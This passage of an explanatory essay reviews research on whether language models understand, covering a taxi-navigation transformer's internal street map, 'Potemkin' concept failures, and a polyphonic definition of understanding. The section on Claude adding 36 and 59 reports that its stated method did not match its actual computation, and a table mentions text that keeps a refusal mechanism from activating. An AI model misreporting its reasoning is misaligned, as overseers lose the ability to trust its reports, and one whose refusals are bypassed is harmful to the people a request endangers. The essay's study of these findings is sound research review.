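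They therefore designed stricter tests, which use longer stretches of a route. In one, two routes with the same destination lead to the same intersection, so a network with a good map should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. In another test, the routes lead to different places, so the continuations should differ. The random-walk network was almost perfect on this test, while the others did badly.

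The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. When a network had to make its lowest-ranked legal move three quarters of the time, the random-walk network completed a valid route in 51% of cases, and the others never did. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map of New York.

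### The map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network. They found a feature for each intersection by averaging the network's activations over all the times the taxi was there, and then used these features to read the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at one of them, they replaced that intersection's feature in the activations with the feature for the other. If the network relies on the features, it should then make the move that would reach the destination from the other intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the change and 8% with the features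 of random intersections.

A map also needs streets connecting its intersections. To test for these, the researchers activated the feature for one intersection, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersections' features grew most. Among 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The network has a separate representation of the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal moves and reaching the destination therefore depend partly on different mechanisms.

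The network usually fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. Its thousands of intersection features overlap, since nearly all the differences among them lie in 244 dimensions. This does little harm while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. But the rides used to draw the map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The signal weakens after 60 or more moves with at least 20 still to go, which hardly ever happened in training. The feature for a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the network may make a move that would be legal there but isn't legal where the taxi is. When the researchers generated rides like those used for the map, these situations accounted for 5.4% of the positions and 57.4% of the failures.

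Intersections that allow the same moves tend to have overlapping features, so the network is most likely to confuse places where the same moves are legal, which limits the effect of these errors. It also uses its record of recent positions to find its place again.

When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. They also repeated the test with two routes to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had the right position after both routes. The failures came later, when the continuation took the taxi into unfamiliar territory.

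### Who was right about the taxi network

The two groups partly mean different things by "having a map". Vafa and colleagues define recovering a domain's structure as being able to produce every valid sequence and no invalid ones. The random-walk network fails by that definition, whatever is inside it. Dr Benchmark, who thought that understanding consists partly in scoring well on a test, could accept every finding about the network's features without changing his verdict.

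But Vafa and colleagues also inferred from the bad routes that the network's map was incoherent, and for the random-walk network this now looks wrong. Their practical warning is still right, because a driver with a perfect map will get lost if she doesn't know where she is, and the map is then little help to her passengers.

Their verdict is better supported for the other two networks. Only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on the shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes, met the standard that 99.6% met in the random-walk network. So the network that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the poorest maps.

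Yet a probe had recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of examples for both networks. The methods differ, and an average over examples can hide poor results at places the routes seldom visit. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may wrongly suggest that an implicit world model is sound. The probe's accuracy was better evidence for the random-walk network because changing the features also changed that network's moves as predicted.

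Some of the failures may also reflect too little training. The original networks went through their training routes once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one pass generally isn't enough for performance to level off, and that networks with more layers do better. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network had a comparable map but lost its place about a third as often.

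### A sound circuit outweighed, and a shortcut that worked

Queloz and Beckmann, who also worked on the taxi study, describe a similar failure in logical reasoning in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. Marco Valentino and colleagues identified a circuit that evaluates arguments by their logical form, but other mechanisms respond to the subject matter and can outweigh it. For example, a model readily accepts that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. Both arguments are valid, assuming there are apples. They also differ slightly in form, since one conclusion is about all apples and the other about some, so a cleaner comparison would change only the subject matter.

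Some of the best evidence that a model can contain a sound mechanism and still give the wrong answer comes from a study by Rai and colleagues, also cited by Queloz and Beckmann, of how models close parentheses. The models made mistakes when unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, which is hard to explain unless the models already contained most of what they needed.

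Success can be just as misleading. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it did so reliably. But some actors' names appeared more often in one kind of review, and parts of the network used those names to shift the verdict before the network had fully processed the review. Replacing a name with one that usually went with the opposite verdict often changed the answer.

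Swapping the names is a behavioural test that someone could have run without looking inside the network. The network's mechanism therefore conflicts only with its success on a narrow set of reviews, not with all of its observable behaviour. Looking inside is still useful because it can show which of the many possible swaps to try.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They named the failure to do so after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

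Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument from the fact that an exam includes only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For instance, somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone set, can therefore rule out all the misunderstandings that people have. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it may answer these questions correctly and still not understand the concept.

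The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task:

- decide whether an example fits the concept;
- produce an example that meets certain conditions;
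- edit an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

The table gives the failure rates for four of the models and for all seven together.

| Model | Wrong about whether an example fits | Failed to produce an example | Failed to edit an example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
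| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published error rates for deciding whether an example fits are twice those in the table. The researchers doubled them so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

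A model might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or it might apply the concept inconsistently. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and then classify those same examples in a separate query. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its examples in about 32% of cases, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini did so in about 1.5%. GPT-4o's failures therefore can't all come from a consistent misunderstanding.

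In a more general test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The published rate of disagreement averaged 0.62, but this figure was again doubled, so models disagreed with the expected grade about 31% of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, undoes the doubling, which reduces the rate for Llama 3.3 from 0.82 to 0.41. The doubling is legitimate, but 0.82 does not mean that the model failed 82% of the time.

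Mancoridis and colleagues call the result of this test a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model that wrongly rejects its own correct answer has also misunderstood the concept. That inference seems too quick, because someone who understands what second cousins are can still miscount the generations in a complicated family.

The comparison with people is a bigger weakness. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples of the models' errors and give no results from people doing the same tasks. Most teachers have met students who could recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers partly address this by also requiring a model to judge some examples correctly before it counted as passing the keystones. Models that met this higher standard did only modestly better on further questions. This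 makes the gap between defining and applying concepts harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in people.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the results but question the comparison with a fake village. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its words didn't rhyme, so there was something behind the façade. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it lacked a mechanism for choosing rhymes, had one and didn't use it, or used it and had the result overruled. This limits their reading too, because nobody had looked inside GPT-4o to see which of these happened.

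### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined two calculations. One pathway used stored associations between sums and their answers to estimate the total at about 92. Another used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total had to end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. This method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, because the possible answers are 10 apart.

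When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had added the numbers in a different way.

The false account matters a good deal to anyone who wants to monitor a model by asking for its reasons, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that Claude understands addition. One of the abilities Hills describes is explaining something in one's own words. Claude can explain why 36 and 59 make 95, and it can get the answer, but its explanation doesn't describe how it did so. A teacher can usually tell from a pupil's explanation whether the pupil knows a sound method and whether he used it, but Claude's explanation is evidence only of whether it knows one.

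### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann think that a language model has no single store of understanding behind everything it does on a subject. If it had one, all of these cases would be puzzling. They compare a network to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on the table, add their own and leave. Some are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury must eventually return one verdict. In a network, each layer is a day's jury and the activations are the notes. They call such a system *polyphonic*, a word for music with several independent voices.

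Chen and colleagues' 2026 search for circuits in GPT-2 supports this picture. The researchers looked for small sets of connections that could perform a task with all the others blocked. Twenty searches found several circuits that had little in common, whereas they should have kept finding the same one if the task depended on a single circuit.

Queloz and Beckmann hold that sound circuitry, which tracks the parts of a domain that matter, is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They set four conditions, and a model can fail any one of them while meeting those above it in the table.

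| Condition | What happens if it fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound circuitry is present | The model has to rely on memory or shortcuts | A network that has only memorised its training sums |
| The case recruits it | The circuitry stays inactive | Adding certain text to a dangerous request can keep a model's refusal mechanism from activating |
| The case recruits it correctly | The circuitry is active but works on the wrong information | The taxi network uses the map from the wrong position |
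| It controls the output | Other mechanisms outweigh it | A model rejects a valid argument with absurd premises |

The film-review network is hard to place in the table. It might have had no sound way of judging reviews, or it might have had one that the actors' names outweighed.

On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when sound circuitry, correctly activated by that case, controls what it says or does. It understands a domain to the extent that this holds across a stated range of cases and conditions, though the circuitry may differ from case to case. A claim of understanding has to specify the task, because a model that can add may not be able to explain addition. Such a claim gives some reason to trust the model within the stated range, but other evidence can override it.

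Understanding in this sense has *depth*, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry activates correctly and controls the output. The taxi network's map is deep, but its hold is weak on long rides.

Test scores can't easily show whether a system fails because its knowledge is incomplete or because it uses that knowledge unreliably. Suppose two navigation programs each complete 80% of their trips. One is missing some streets but reliably uses the streets it has, while the other has every street but loses its place on a fifth of its trips. More data about the missing streets would help the first program, but the second needs a better way to track its position.

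A study by Venhoff and colleagues suggests that inner mechanisms' weak hold on behaviour may explain a good deal about language models. The researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The base model already had activity patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. When they trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudged the base model's activations towards it, most of the performance gap between the two models disappeared.

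### Two fallacies

Queloz and Beckmann identify two mistakes that people can make even after looking inside a model. One is the *localisation fallacy*, in which someone finds a sound circuit for a task, sees that the model doesn't use it in another case, and concludes that the model doesn't understand what it is doing there.

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses 28 neurons to add months as well as ordinary numbers. If those neurons were inactive on a question about dates, an observer might conclude that the model was guessing, but it could be using a different circuit that also works. Models can switch mechanisms. When GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary, several components copy "Mary" into its answer, and if researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers take over.

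The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is concluding that no understanding lies behind an answer because the answer depends partly on a crude rule. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. Claude's estimate of about 92 is also crude, but combined with the rule about final digits it gives the exact answer, so it would be a mistake to dismiss Claude's method because of the estimate.

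Avoiding these fallacies makes it harder to show that a model *doesn't* understand. A researcher who finds one unused circuit has to consider whether there is another, and one who finds a crude rule has to consider whether other mechanisms correct it. Nobody can search a large network for every possible circuit. It is more practical to base a negative verdict on evidence that an irrelevant change alters the answer, as with the actors' names.

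### Does the definition describe understanding or reliability?

Queloz and Beckmann's definition requires reliability that comes from a match between the model's workings and the domain. Reliability alone doesn't satisfy it, since the film-review network was reliable on its usual reviews without using sound circuitry. The taxi network has sound circuitry but still isn't reliable on long rides.

This may still not be enough for understanding. The adding circuit in a pocket calculator matches the structure of addition, responds to every sum that fits on the display and controls the answer, so the calculator would understand addition deeply and firmly by the same standard. Someone who thinks understanding includes being able to explain, or knowing what numbers are, will say the definition leaves out something important.

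Queloz and Beckmann could accept that the calculator understands a very narrow target, much as Freeborn accepts that EQUATION understands something about falling objects. Queloz and Beckmann aim to guide trust in machines, and a doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis may need no more than this narrow understanding.

Requiring a model to recruit its circuitry correctly also risks circularity. If a wrong answer were enough to show incorrect recruitment, "it understood this case" would mean little more than "it got this case right". The taxi study avoids this because the researchers could compare the taxi position represented inside the network with the real one without considering whether the next move was legal.

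A defender of a model could also abuse the distinction between depth and hold by blaming every failure on hold. Anyone who blames hold should have to show that the sound circuitry exists and that helping it improves the results. Beckmann and colleagues did both, though about 28% of detours still failed after they strengthened the taxi's position. Since two of them also proposed the definition, a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be useful.

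### Can anyone check it in the largest models?

Manhattan was an unusually convenient subject because the researchers had the true map and the taxi's true position at every step. This let them find a feature for each intersection and see when it was wrong. Nobody has comparable information for many of the subjects people ask about. If doctors don't know what causes a disease, for example, it's hard to tell which of a model's inner states correspond to the causes.

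The largest models are also too complex for anyone to reconstruct completely. Queloz and Beckmann reply that checking one claim doesn't require a complete reconstruction. Researchers can look for the circuitry behind a type of task and test whether it controls the answers. Findings in small models show that networks of this kind *can* form sound circuits, and some evidence suggests that larger ones generalise better. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that developers increasingly publish findings about a model's inner workings when they release it.

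This is reasonable, but showing that small networks can form sound circuits doesn't show that a particular large model has formed one for a particular task. Even if it has, someone deciding whether to trust one answer needs to know that the model used the circuit correctly that time. Most users can't inspect a commercial model's activations.

When nobody can inspect a model's internals, Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing it on difficult new cases, changing details that should and shouldn't matter, and checking whether it can explain, predict and apply ideas as well as answer questions. They say these tests offer hints rather than conclusive evidence. For the largest models, their definition therefore mostly specifies what would have to be true for a model to understand, while much of the available evidence is still behavioural, as it was for Turing's examiner.

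### Are people so different?

People also use many mechanisms at once. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, and mention that different routes through the brain can support the same ability, so one can take over when another fails. They think the difference is that people's abilities usually go together, partly because people use pen and paper, practice and the criticism of others to organise what they know.

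This is plausible, but they give no measurement of how closely these abilities go together in people, and there are well-known exceptions. Good cooks and athletes often can't explain what they do. Psychologists have long known that people are more willing to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and much the same happened in the models with the sound logic circuit. Few people would conclude that someone who makes this mistake has no grasp of logic.

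Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) warn against what they call anthropocentric bias in judging language models. Queloz and Beckmann explain this bias as applying a conception of understanding based on people to systems that may work very differently. In one of Millière and Rathkopf's examples, a model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited number of computational steps, so it may fail at a problem that it could solve if it were allowed to write down intermediate results. Similarly, a person might need paper to multiply two long numbers, but nobody would say that she didn't understand multiplication.

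Mancoridis and colleagues start from much the same observation, that models may not fail in the ways people do, and use it to argue that success on a human exam can't be taken at face value. Millière and Rathkopf use it to argue for caution about failures, which is compatible with that conclusion. With a model, a correct definition is weaker evidence of being able to apply a concept than it is with most people, and a bad poem is weaker evidence of having no grasp of rhyme.

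Researchers could measure how much models and people differ by asking both to define the same concepts, apply them to the same new examples and judge their own answers, with the same opportunity to write things down first. If people who gave correct definitions also misclassified about a quarter of the examples, the models' failures would look much more ordinary.
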